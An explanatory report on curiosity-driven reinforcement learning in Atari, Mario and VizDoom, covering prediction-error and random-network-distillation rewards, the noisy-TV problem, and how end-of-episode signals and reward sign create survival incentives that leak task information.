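# Why Reward-Free Curiosity Agents Avoid Death, and What Episode Ends Reveal About the Task

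## What are curiosity rewards, episodes and end-of-episode signals?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward usually comes from the task, such as points in a video game or the distance a robot has covered. Curiosity-driven learning supplements or replaces this reward with one that the program computes for itself, which is large when the program has predicted badly what would happen next. The idea goes back to two papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, whose formulas Bhaskara and Wang (2026) set out and extend in *Curiosity-Critic*. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained programs on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and many of these programs scored well although they never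 received the score as a reward. What happens when a game ends, and whether the learning algorithm receives a signal that it has ended, have little to do with curiosity but affect how to interpret that result.

### Agents, rewards and returns

The Atari game Breakout is a running example in this report. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bat a ball into a wall of bricks at the top, and earns points for each brick the ball destroys. The version that researchers use has a colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels, five lives and four actions (do nothing, fire, move right, move left), according to the *Breakout* page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for a standard collection of Atari games. "Fire" serves the ball at the start and after each lost life. If the player never presses it, the game stays idle, so the player scores no points and the game never ends.

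The learning program is the *agent* and the game is its *environment*. At every time step the agent receives an *observation* and picks an *action*, and the environment returns the next observation. In the Atari experiments of Burda and colleagues, each observation was a stack of the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. They used several frames because a single frame of Breakout does not show which way the ball is moving. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Here it is a neural network that gives each available action a probability, and the agent learns by adjusting that network.

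The environment supplies *extrinsic reward* for the task, such as points in Breakout. The agent computes *intrinsic reward* for itself, whatever the task. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) adds the two at each step. For a purely curious agent, the extrinsic reward is always zero.

A good move in Breakout pays off only later, when the ball reaches the wall, so learning algorithms judge actions by the *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow:

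$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The survey also interprets discounting as if the interaction had a chance of $1 - \gamma$ of stopping at each step. On that interpretation, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ plans over roughly 100 steps.

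The *value function* $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it keeps following its current policy. In Breakout, with points as the reward, a screen has a high value when the ball is climbing towards a gap in the wall and a low value when the ball is about to slip past the paddle. The agent estimates these values from experience, usually with a neural network, and then favours the actions that turned out better than the estimate.

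### Lives, game over and the reset

An *episode* is one run of play from a starting state to an ending. A Breakout player who loses a ball loses a life, but the broken wall stays as it is and the next serve continues the same episode. Losing the fifth and last ball ends the game and the episode, and play returns to the opening of the game. Farama Foundation's *Environments* page describes a life count that is stored separately from the flags for an ending. A programmer can still use the count to treat every lost life as an ending, so "death" does not always mean the same event in different papers.

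Two things normally happen when an episode ends. One is the *reset*, which returns the environment to a starting state with a full wall and five lives. The other is the *end-of-episode signal*, a flag often called "done" that goes to the learning algorithm. The reset is visible on the screen, but the signal is not part of the game, so a researcher can withhold it without changing the game. As OpenAI explains in its summary of the curiosity research, the environment usually emits the next observation, a reward and an indicator of episode end, but the large-scale study required only the observation. An agent trained this way sees a screen with a half-demolished wall followed by one with a complete wall, and nothing marks that step as special.

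The flag can also stand for two different kinds of ending. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor to the widely used OpenAI Gym software. It separates *termination*, an ending caused by the state the environment has reached, from *truncation*, an ending caused by a time limit. Running out of lives in Breakout is a termination, while stopping the game after a fixed number of steps is a truncation. OpenAI Gym did not separate the two clearly.

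Towers and colleagues use a race with a fixed number of laps to show why the difference matters. If the finish counts as a termination, an agent loses nothing if it would crash just after crossing the line, because the episode has already ended. If the finish counts as a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race would continue, so it drives somewhat slower and stays on the track.

### Where the signal enters learning

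Most current algorithms do not wait for an episode to finish before they update the value function. After a single step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, they compute a target and move their estimate of $V(s)$ some way towards it:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - d)\,V(s')$$

Here $d$ is the end-of-episode signal, equal to 1 at an ending and 0 otherwise. The term $V(s')$ is the agent's current estimate of all the reward that will follow state $s'$. Using one estimate to improve another is called *bootstrapping*. It works because each step adds some real information, the reward $r$, which over many steps spreads backwards from the states where rewards occur to the states that lead there. Both 2018 curiosity papers discussed here train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses rewards from several steps where this formula uses one, but the signal still excludes anything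 after the ending from the estimate.

Suppose the last ball in Breakout drops past the paddle, the reward at that step is 0, and the agent's estimate for the opening screen is 10. If $d = 1$, the target is 0, however valuable the opening screen is. If $d = 0$ and the algorithm takes the opening screen as the next state, the target is $0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$. The same thing happens in the game in both cases, and the only difference is $d$, a single bit in the learning rule.

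The end-of-episode bit can change behaviour a great deal, even when the episode ends only because of a time limit. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for hopping forward. When they made the time limit part of the task and gave the agent the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, which they call a "photo finish". When they instead set the target to $r$ alone at true terminations and kept bootstrapping at timeouts, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

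Pardo and colleagues drop the cut-off only for endings that are not part of the task. In their large-scale curiosity study, Burda and colleagues drop it for every ending, including game over, so death becomes, in their words, "just another transition". Setting $d$ to 0 throughout replaces the *episodic return*, which stops when the episode ends, with a *non-episodic return*, which continues across resets.

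Withholding the end-of-episode signal goes further than the usual handling of a timeout. At a timeout, the algorithm bootstraps from the last state before the reset, as if play had continued. Without the signal, it bootstraps from the state that actually comes next, which is the opening after the reset. The agent gets the value of that opening when it dies, so death can still leave it worse off. Withholding the signal also removes the automatic value of zero after death, which matters because the agent can learn something about the task from the signal.

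### Prediction error as a reward

The *curiosity reward* is the error of the agent's own predictions. In the form that the large-scale study uses, it is

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ the action and $x_{t+1}$ the observation that follows. The function $\phi$ turns an observation into a list of numbers, its *features*, and $f$ is a second network, the forward model, which tries to predict the features of the next observation from the current observation and the action. The agent acts, the two lists are compared, and the squared distance between them becomes the reward for that step. The forward model then trains on the same experience, so that its next guess in a similar situation will be better.

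In Breakout, a prediction can be wrong when the ball hits a pattern of bricks the agent has rarely seen, and OpenAI reports spikes of intrinsic reward at new brick configurations early in training. OpenAI also notes that the agent earns curiosity reward for a rise in the score only if the screen shows the score and the forward model failed to predict the new digits. Those digits then count like any other unexpected change in the picture.

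The choice of $\phi$ determines which prediction errors produce reward. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If it had to predict every pixel, it would keep mispredicting the leaves indefinitely, even though they don't affect what it can do. Burda and colleagues compared four choices of $\phi$.

- Raw pixels throw nothing away, but they are numerous and hard to predict, and small irrelevant details can dominate the error.
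- Random features come from a network that keeps its random initial weights for good, so they never shift during training, though they may miss something important.
- Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to work out which action led from one observation to the next, which favours the things the agent controls (the paddle, for instance) and may leave out things it cannot immediately affect.
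- Autoencoder features come from a network trained to compress an observation and reconstruct it, which preserves most of the content, sometimes including noise, but changes as that network learns.

With any choice of features, the reward for an event shrinks as the event becomes familiar. The forward model learns from what the agent has already experienced, and neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. A sequence that the agent has played through a thousand times therefore yields little reward, even if it yielded a lot at first. The policy has to keep adapting as the rewards change, and the researchers rescale the rewards during training to keep learning stable.

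### Random network distillation

A second method keeps the idea of prediction error and changes the question. In *random network distillation* (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a few months after the large-scale study, a target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A predictor network receives the same observation and learns to reproduce the target's output. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs on the next observation:

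$$r_t = \lVert \hat{f}(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the fixed target and $\hat{f}$ is the predictor. The target's output is arbitrary but fixed for each observation, and the predictor matches it well only on observations similar to those it was trained on.

RND and curiosity over random features both use a frozen random network, but they reward different things. With random features, the forward model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, so the reward reflects how surprising the step was. In RND, the predictor is given the observation itself, so the reward reflects how unfamiliar the screen is. Bhaskara and Wang describe RND as a soft form of counting visits. A Breakout screen with a rare arrangement of bricks would earn a high RND reward even if the agent's last move made it entirely predictable.

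A good enough predictor might copy the target network on every possible input, and then nothing would look new. Burda and colleagues tested for this using images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on unseen images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, as a measure of novelty should, and ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy. This toy test shows the mechanism working as intended, but it cannot settle how the method behaves over billions of game frames.

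### The noisy-TV problem

Prediction error works poorly as a reward when outcomes are random, because practice can't make them predictable and the reward for observing them never fades. A curious agent can stay in front of a television showing static indefinitely, a standard example that Pathak and colleagues credit to Schmidhuber. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a 3D maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently.

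Atari games are deterministic, so such static is rarer there, but researchers often add randomness on purpose. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose, which stops agents from memorising a winning sequence. OpenAI found that this made moving between rooms unpredictable in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of exploration. RND was partly a response to this, since its prediction problem always has a fixed answer. OpenAI calls RND immune to the problem, but that looks too strong because every frame of static is a new picture. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) count RND among the methods that need massive amounts of data before they filter out noise. Their method rewards improvement in prediction instead of prediction error, while Bhaskara and Wang subtract an estimate of the error that no further training could remove.

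## What happened when agents were trained on curiosity alone?

Pathak and colleagues (2017) and Burda and colleagues (2018) argued that an agent can learn to play a game with no reward except its own prediction error. The 2017 study tested this in two games, and the 2018 study extended it to 54 environments. The later study also changed the learning algorithm, the amount of training and the treatment of death, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to any one change.

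### A maze and a platform game

Pathak and colleagues trained agents in VizDoom, a research platform built on the 3D shooter Doom, and in Super Mario Bros., where the player runs and jumps through levels with enemies and pits. The curiosity reward was the error in predicting inverse-dynamics features. They trained the policy with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), running twenty copies of the agent at once.

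The VizDoom map had nine rooms joined by corridors. An episode lasted at most 2,100 steps, and the farthest rooms were more than 250 steps from the start even by the best route. With no reward from the game, the curious agent learned to follow corridors from room to room, and it crossed the entire map many times. An agent that acted at random often got stuck against a wall. Pathak and colleagues illustrate the contrast with only five maps, three for the curious agent and two for the random one, so the evidence is thin. But unlike in the games that followed, an episode in the maze ends only when the agent finds a vest or runs out of time, so the curious agent's wandering can't be a by-product of trying not to die.

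In Mario, the agent is constantly at risk of dying. It chose among 14 button combinations, and to make a long jump it had to pick the same one up to 12 times in a row. Trained on curiosity alone, it learned to cross more than 30% of the first level. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it got no reward for doing either.

Pathak and colleagues suggest "one possible reason" for the dodging. An agent that enemies keep killing sees only a small part of the game. Its predictions there become accurate and its curiosity saturates, so it can keep earning reward only by surviving long enough to reach somewhere new. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against alternatives. They also don't mention withholding the end-of-episode signal, an issue that Burda and colleagues later said earlier reward-free work had neglected. If the agent was trained with that signal, it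 had a second reason to dodge, because death would have cut off all further curiosity reward.

The agent's progress stopped at a pit 38% of the way through the level. Clearing the pit required a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent fell in and died before it saw the far side, so it never received a reward that could have taught it to make the jump. Curiosity can reward an agent for reaching a new place, but only once the agent has reached it by luck.

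### Forty-eight Atari games without the score

Besides the 48 Atari games, the 2018 study covered Super Mario Bros., two tasks in a robot simulator called Roboschool, a version of Pong with curious agents controlling both paddles, and two 3D mazes, one with the television described earlier. Burda and colleagues trained with PPO and usually ran 128 copies of an environment in parallel, or 32 for the robots and mazes. They found that running many copies made learning much more stable because each update drew on more varied experience. Unless otherwise stated, their curves average three runs with different random seeds.

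The agents received neither the score nor the end-of-episode signal. Burda and colleagues used the score only to evaluate the agents and describe it as "just a proxy" for exploration, since a game can award points for things unrelated to finding anything new.

A first comparison on eight Atari games and Mario narrowed the choice of features. Curiosity over raw pixels did badly in every game. Autoencoder features did reasonably well but made training somewhat unstable, so only random features and inverse-dynamics features were tested on the full set of 48 games. In most of the eight Atari games the score rose during training, and in some it became comparable to that of agents trained on the score itself.

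For the full set, Burda and colleagues report how often a curious agent collected more game reward than an agent choosing random actions. They give two slightly different pairs of figures:

| Features | Main text | Appendix, "for the majority of the training process" |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | 75% of games | about 71% |
| Random | 70% of games | about 67% |

The two counts differ by a game or two out of 48. The appendix counts games in which the curious agent stayed ahead for most of training, while Burda and colleagues don't specify when in training they made the main text's comparison. An agent can pull ahead late or fall back after a good start, so the counts can differ, but the paper does not reconcile them. Both sets of figures put inverse-dynamics features slightly ahead of random features, and in a direct comparison they did better in only 55% of the games.

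### How low the bar is

Beating random play takes little skill in most Atari games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints the standard reference scores for random play and for a professional human tester. Random play averages 1.7 points in Breakout against the human's 30.5, 307 against 6,952 in Ms. Pac-Man, and 68 against 42,055 in Seaquest. An agent that scored 100 in Seaquest would count as a success in the 2018 tally even though it played only slightly better than chance.

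The tally also doesn't show how large each win was. An agent no better than random would still come out ahead in roughly half the games through noise, so the fair comparison for the 67% to 75% figures is 50%. Winning 34 games out of 48 is more than luck would usually produce, but it leaves about 14 games in which curiosity gave no advantage or did harm. Burda and colleagues note that in some games the agent behaved almost randomly or even seemed to minimise the score. OpenAI's summary of the work describes behaviour ranging from seemingly random actions to deliberate interaction with the game.

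The aggregate results support the modest claim that curiosity usually beats having no objective at all. The evidence for the more striking claim, that curiosity can produce skilled play, comes from fewer environments, the best known of which is Mario.

### Eleven levels of Mario, a walking robot and two balls

With PPO and a hundred times more training, the Mario agent passed several levels, whereas in 2017 it got through only a third of one. Burda and colleagues then raised the number of parallel games from 128 to 2,048, and the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. They plotted its progress against the number of network updates, and each update with 2,048 games uses sixteen times as many frames as one with 128. The result therefore shows how far curiosity can go with a lot of experience, but they don't claim that it learns efficiently. They take this as a sign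 that purely curious agents will improve as the underlying learning algorithms do.

Mario suits this kind of reward unusually well. The aim of the game is to reach new parts of a level, and OpenAI points out that these contain details the agent could not have predicted.

For the robot juggling task, Burda and colleagues gave a simulated Pong table one paddle and two balls. The agent saw only pixels and chose among 25 paddle movements. It learned to intercept and strike the balls when they came into its area. The number of bounces was a rough measure of how much it interacted with them.

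The other robot, an "ant" with eight controllable joints, learned something like walking on a racetrack. The task's own reward measures distance along the track, but a curious agent has no reason to prefer that direction, so Burda and colleagues offer a video as evidence instead of a score. The video suggests that curiosity can teach a robot to move without a designer specifying a route, but it can't show how reliably this happens.

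### Do the skills carry over to new levels?

An agent that has played one level for millions of steps may have memorised the level rather than learned the game. To check this, Pathak and colleagues moved the agent they had trained on Mario's first level to the next two, with curiosity still the only reward. They measured the average distance it covered, which was 711 units on the first level.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
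|---|---|---|
| Level 1 agent with no further training | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1 agent after 1.5 million more iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New agent, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New agent, longer training | 456 (3.5 million) | 42 (5 million) |

On Level 2 the old policy was useless at first but adapted quickly. Its final average was almost the same as that of the new agent with longer training, though it got beyond 600 units more often, in 43% of attempts against 28%. On Level 3 the old policy worked fairly well straight away and then got worse with more training. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a hard spot and had already learned to predict everything before it, so its reward fell almost to zero and the policy slowly degenerated. They compare this to boredom. Skills learned from curiosity can evidently fade once the curiosity reward runs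 out, which wouldn't happen in the same way with a score that rewards the same feat every time.

Burda and colleagues ran a similar test in 2018, again with further training on curiosity alone. Experience on Level 1-1 helped strongly on Level 1-2 with both kinds of features. On Level 1-3 the benefit was weaker, and only inverse-dynamics features showed it. They attribute the difference to a change of colour scheme from day to night. Pathak and colleagues also blame a change from day to night for poor transfer, but they say Level 2 is the night level and Level 3 resembles Level 1. Even so, in both studies further training worked well on the second level and less well on the third. The difficulty of the levels may explain this pattern as well as colour does.

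Both experiments trained on a single level, which now looks like a severe handicap. *Stack more levels* (2026), a study of Mario agents not limited to curiosity, notes that it had been unclear whether any agent that learns without a model of the game could reliably win levels it had never seen. It reports that this is possible, mostly by adding more levels to the training set. The 2017 and 2018 transfer results are consistent with this. They show that some skill carries over to new levels, but not that curiosity alone produces a general Mario player.

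Pathak and colleagues found a more practical kind of transfer in VizDoom. They trained an agent on one map with curiosity alone, then moved it to a map with different textures and a reward for reaching a distant goal. It learned faster and reached a higher reward than an agent trained from scratch on both curiosity and the goal reward.

### The comparison that is missing

The 2018 agents played without an end-of-episode signal, so the signal cannot explain their scores, which is an improvement on 2017. But Burda and colleagues report no matching runs of curiosity-only agents with the signal left in. They kept the signal only in some small additional experiments on five Atari games where points are rare, and those agents also received the score as a reward.

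As a result, the study does not measure how removing the signal affected scores. With the signal, scores might have been much higher or about the same, and the effect could differ from game to game. A comparison with the 2017 Mario agent can't isolate the effect either. That agent did far worse, but it also used a different algorithm and had a hundredth of the training.

### Replications and later reward-free results

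Later researchers have repeated parts of this work, usually with changes to the protocol. *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019) followed the original most closely. It introduced a curiosity reward based on motion between frames, removed the end-of-episode signal, and tested agents on intrinsic reward alone in Mario and five Atari games. In Mario, its agents reached high-scoring states more often than agents with earlier curiosity rewards.

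The most careful work on Mario is *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), a library that re-implements eight kinds of intrinsic reward. The team trained agents with each kind for 10 million steps, using ten random seeds and no access to the game's reward. They report 30% for the method of Pathak and colleagues, the same as the original 2017 figure. But their summary table labels its numbers as the share of episodes that solve the task, while the 2017 figure was the share of the level that the agent crossed. The table also gives 50% for another method, while an appendix gives 100% for that method after the same number of steps. The replication supports the general finding that curious agents make progress in Mario, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

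Yuan and colleagues found that RND scored zero in Mario unless they rescaled each observation by a running average and spread, and that almost every method failed to explore unless they also rescaled its rewards. An agent "trained on curiosity alone" therefore still relies on a good deal of engineering. They chose Mario because exploring it well correlates strongly with doing well at the task. That makes it useful for comparing curiosity methods, but success there is weak evidence that curiosity suits games in general.

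*BYOL-Explore* (2022) tested a newer method on ten Atari games that are hard to explore. The method's reward is also a prediction error, but in features that the agent learns as part of the same prediction task. Without access to the score, it was the only method in the comparison to get a positive score in Pitfall, where the player mostly loses points. The comparison uses the maximum score each agent reached at any time in training, over three seeds, which overstates the performance of an agent that plays well briefly and then moves on to something else.

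The largest recent set of scores comes from Santana, Costa and Colombini (2025), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*. They built a forward model from small competing modules and trained agents on its prediction error alone in 18 Atari games. Their agent outscored their own re-run of the 2018 method in 16 of them. Nine of the games also have standard reference scores, and for these the last column gives the share of the gap between random and human scores that the new agent covered.

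| Game | Random play | 2018 method, re-run | Santana and colleagues | Human | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 228 | 291 | 536 | 7,128 | 4% |
| Amidar | 6 | 14 | 66 | 1,720 | 4% |
| Asterix | 210 | 110 | 2,465 | 8,503 | 27% |
| Battle Zone | 2,360 | 1,900 | 6,300 | 37,188 | 11% |
| Freeway | 0 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 11% |
| James Bond | 29 | 35 | 245 | 303 | 79% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 259 | 80 | 510 | 22,736 | 1% |
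| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 380 | 1,358 | 6,952 | 16% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 88 | 402 | 42,055 | 1% |

The new agent beats random play in all nine games but is still far from human play in most of them. The re-run of the 2018 method does worse than random play in three games and barely better in several others.

These numbers don't measure how well the original 2018 agents played. Santana and colleagues replaced the original way of rescaling observations because they found that it typically made the policy collapse after 50 million steps. They also capped episodes at 4,500 steps and state that they "consider death endgame in all experiments". If this means that losing one life ended the game, the agents had shorter games in which to score than the reference players did. It also suggests that the learning algorithm treated death as an ending, whereas Burda and colleagues had removed such endings. The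 averages come from ten games played after training, so their spread does not show how much the results would vary if someone trained the agents again.

### Where the field stands in 2026

Few researchers now train an agent on curiosity alone to see how high it scores. In one line of work, reward-free play became preparation for training with reward. *APS* (2021) describes a protocol in which agents play Atari games for 250 million steps without reward, then train briefly with reward, and are scored only after that second phase. *Behavior From the Void* (2021) used the same approach and reached 2,615 points in Alien, about five times what Santana and colleagues' agent scored with no reward at all. The two methods differ in other ways too, but scores from this protocol depend partly on the reward phase, so they don't measure the effect of curiosity alone.

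Other work uses curiosity to supplement the task's reward. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) adds a prediction-error bonus to the task reward of agents built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. It also reports a problem it calls "curiosity drain", in which the bonus vanishes early because the predictor learns too fast.

Researchers who still study exploration without reward tend to measure it directly. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) removes the task reward in three environments and reports how many of the possible states each agent visits. Hou and colleagues also count visited states to test pure exploration in a 3D maze. They use the score to evaluate only agents that also receive it as a reward. State coverage avoids an ambiguity in the 2018 results, since in some games an agent can raise its score by staying alive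 in a familiar place, which doesn't increase its coverage.

Another improvement is to compare curious agents with something stronger than random play. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compares two agents with intrinsic rewards to human players in a survival game. It also includes an agent trained on a hand-written reward for achievements and health, as a measure of the best case. These comparisons can show how much of the available skill agents gain through curiosity, which the 2018 tally could not.

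*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent games test. It is a benchmark of ten Game Boy titles, including Pokémon and Zelda games, in which agents may practise but receive no rewards, demonstrations or instructions. Ashok and colleagues cite the 2018 study and write that curiosity can "entirely obviate the need for extrinsic rewards" in simpler settings like Atari. That is too strong, because the 2018 study's agents did no better than chance in some games. Ashok and colleagues add that Game Boy games are much more complex and that curiosity alone cannot clear them.

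In one experiment, curiosity served as a search tool. An agent earned reward for reaching screens unlike any it had seen so far in the episode, and it often settled on a single route to one large novelty, such as the entrance to a new area. A vision-language model then studied the highest-reward stretches of play and wrote a guide to each game, which a second stage used while attempting 500 short tasks. The guides raised the average completion rate from 40.7% to 41.5%, but results varied widely by game. The rate rose from 72% to 88% in Bomberman Pocket and fell by 29% in relative terms in the detective game Deja Vu. Even with a capable model interpreting what the curious agent found, the resulting advice was useful in some games and misleading in others.

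## How can an end-of-episode signal give away the task?

An agent can learn to play Breakout well from a reward unrelated to balls or bricks if it also receives the end-of-episode signal. For this reason, Burda and colleagues withheld the signal from their curious agents. They argue that it often leaks information about the true reward, and that many Atari games become "too simple" if agents receive it. Such a *task leak* is information about the task that an agent gets from something other than its reward.

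### A constant reward that teaches Breakout

Suppose an agent playing Breakout receives +1 at every step while it is alive and nothing after it dies. It gets no extra reward for hitting the ball or breaking bricks, but a longer game brings a larger return. Once the ball is in play, the agent prolongs the game by continuing to hit it. The ball breaks bricks as it bounces, so the score rises too. Burda and colleagues state that this reward is enough for a high score in some games, including Breakout, though they report no scores for such an agent.

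If the reward is a constant $c$ and the episode lasts $T$ steps, the episodic return is

$$G = c\,(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives the following values.

| Steps until death | +1 per step, with signal | −1 per step, with signal | +1 per step, no signal | −1 per step, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | −9.6 | 100 | −100 |
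| 100 | 63.4 | −63.4 | 100 | −100 |
| 500 | 99.3 | −99.3 | 100 | −100 |
| Never dies | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |

With a reward of +1 per step, surviving indefinitely gives about ten times the return of dying after 10 steps. With −1 per step, dying after 10 steps gives a return of −9.6 and surviving indefinitely gives −100, so the agent does best by losing its balls as fast as it can.

Although the return levels off after a few hundred steps, the agent has as much reason to survive at step 500 as at step 10, because it estimates the return afresh at every step. Whenever the last ball is about to slip past the paddle, losing it leaves the agent with a return of about 1, while saving it could be worth up to 100.

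Without the signal, a death is followed by more steps at +1 in the next game, so every policy has a return of 100 and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. This holds only if the reward is also +1 at the moment of death, because a drop to 0 would give the agent information about the ending. The game and the reward are identical with and without the signal, so the preference for long or short games comes entirely from the signal.

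Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, separates the end-of-episode signal from the reset in Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a ball. The agents in this test do receive the task's reward. Hiding the signal but keeping the resets cut one agent's normalised score from 0.996 to 0.0007, and an artificial signal every 29 steps restored it to 0.992. A signal on a fixed timer carries no information about whether the agent caught the ball, so this agent must have needed the signal for some other reason, perhaps to keep its value estimates stable. A fall in score after the signal is removed therefore doesn't by itself prove that the signal leaked the task.

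### Why the sign of the reward matters

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, but it can change that behaviour when returns are episodic. The constant then adds $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ to the return, and the episode length $T$ depends on what the agent does. Under non-episodic returns, it adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

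Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They first show that the agent behaves as if death led to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, even though nobody chose that value. If rewards are never negative and at least one action has a value above 0, the agent avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, staying alive always has a value below 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best.

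In Breakout, the end-of-episode signal sets the value of everything after the episode to zero in the learning target. The curiosity reward is a squared prediction error, so it can't be negative. Under episodic returns, staying alive therefore never lowers the return and may raise it, while dying gives up any reward still to come. This is the *survival incentive*, a preference for long episodes that comes from how returns are computed and not from the task.

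Rescaling curiosity rewards does not stop the end-of-episode signal from discouraging fatal actions. In both the large-scale study and the work on RND, Burda and colleagues divide the rewards by a running estimate of the spread of returns but do not subtract an average, so the rewards stay non-negative. The large-scale study also subtracts the batch average from the *advantages*, which measure how much better each action turned out than the value function predicted. By then the signal has already lowered the value of fatal actions, and subtracting the same number from every advantage does not change how the actions rank.

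The incentive also doesn't require the prediction error to track novelty. If a forward model never improved and its squared error were always 0.2, the curiosity reward would be constant. Surviving indefinitely would be worth 20, while dying after 10 steps would be worth 1.9. With the end-of-episode signal left in, this agent would have the same reason to keep the ball in play as one that receives +1 per step. Its score could be mistaken for a success of curiosity, even though its reward was the same for new and old screens. To rule this out, an experimenter could train a second agent on a constant reward, with the same signal, and compare the scores.

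A survival incentive does not always produce the longest possible episode, because its strength depends on how much reward the agent expects from staying alive. If familiar play yields 0.01 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, playing forever is worth only 1, so a fatal leap that yields a single prediction error of 5 is the better choice. The incentive also weakens as the forward model improves, although dividing the reward by a running estimate of its spread may partly restore it.

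Other curiosity rewards can have a different sign. Burda and colleagues first define their reward as *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forward model assigns to what happened. If the model's predictions follow a bell curve with fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $n$ features, the surprisal is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2 + \frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

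The second term is a constant, and they keep only the squared error. Without an end-of-episode signal, the constant would not change which policy is best. It could matter a great deal with the signal, because it is negative whenever $\sigma^2$ is below about 0.16. An agent that predicted well would then receive negative rewards and have a reason to end the episode.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) makes the sign of the bonus an explicit setting. The bonus is $\alpha(\beta - C)$, where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $C$ runs from 0 to 1, with high values when the agent could reach the current view in a few steps from views it has already stored during the episode. With $\beta = 1$ the bonus is never negative, while with $\beta = 0.5$ familiar views incur a penalty. Savinov and colleagues note that this choice could bias episodes to be shorter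 or longer. They found that 0.5 works well when episodes have a fixed length and preferred 1 when the length can vary.

### Failure, success and neutral endings

Whether a survival incentive helps the agent with the task depends on what ends the episode. Game designers may end it at a failure, such as losing the last life, or at a success, such as reaching a goal. An ending can also be neutral, as when a clock runs out or either side wins a match.

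Designers often make the task's own reward positive or negative to suit how the episode ends. ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments* describes the standard tasks for the 3D research platform that Pathak and colleagues used. Several of these tasks give a small reward or penalty for every *tic*, the game's basic unit of time. The last column below follows from the arithmetic above and is not an experimental result.

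| Task | What ends the episode | Task reward per tic | What a constant positive reward would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Cover | Death | +1 | Dodging fireballs |
| Health Gathering | Death or timeout | +1 | Collecting medkits |
| Basic | Killing the monster or timeout | −1 | Leaving the monster alive |
| My Way Home | Reaching the vest or timeout | −0.0001 | Staying away from the vest |
| Predict Position | The only rocket hitting the monster or a wall, or timeout | −0.0001 | Never firing |

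When episodes end because the agent fails, the end-of-episode signal leaks information that helps the agent do the task. In Take Cover, it leaks the whole task, because the task reward is just +1 per tic. An agent trained with a constant positive reward and the end-of-episode signal is therefore training on the task itself. In Breakout, the task reward is different, but longer games usually have higher scores.

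Even when a mistake ends the episode, the benefit of a novelty bonus may be too small to notice. In one task from *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026), agents must repeat ten symbols in reverse order, and the first wrong symbol ends the episode. The study's two novelty bonuses are never negative, so both should favour correct answers, which prolong the episode. Neither changed the success rate by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents also received the task's reward, and the bonus had a weight of only 0.03, so a survival incentive could add little.

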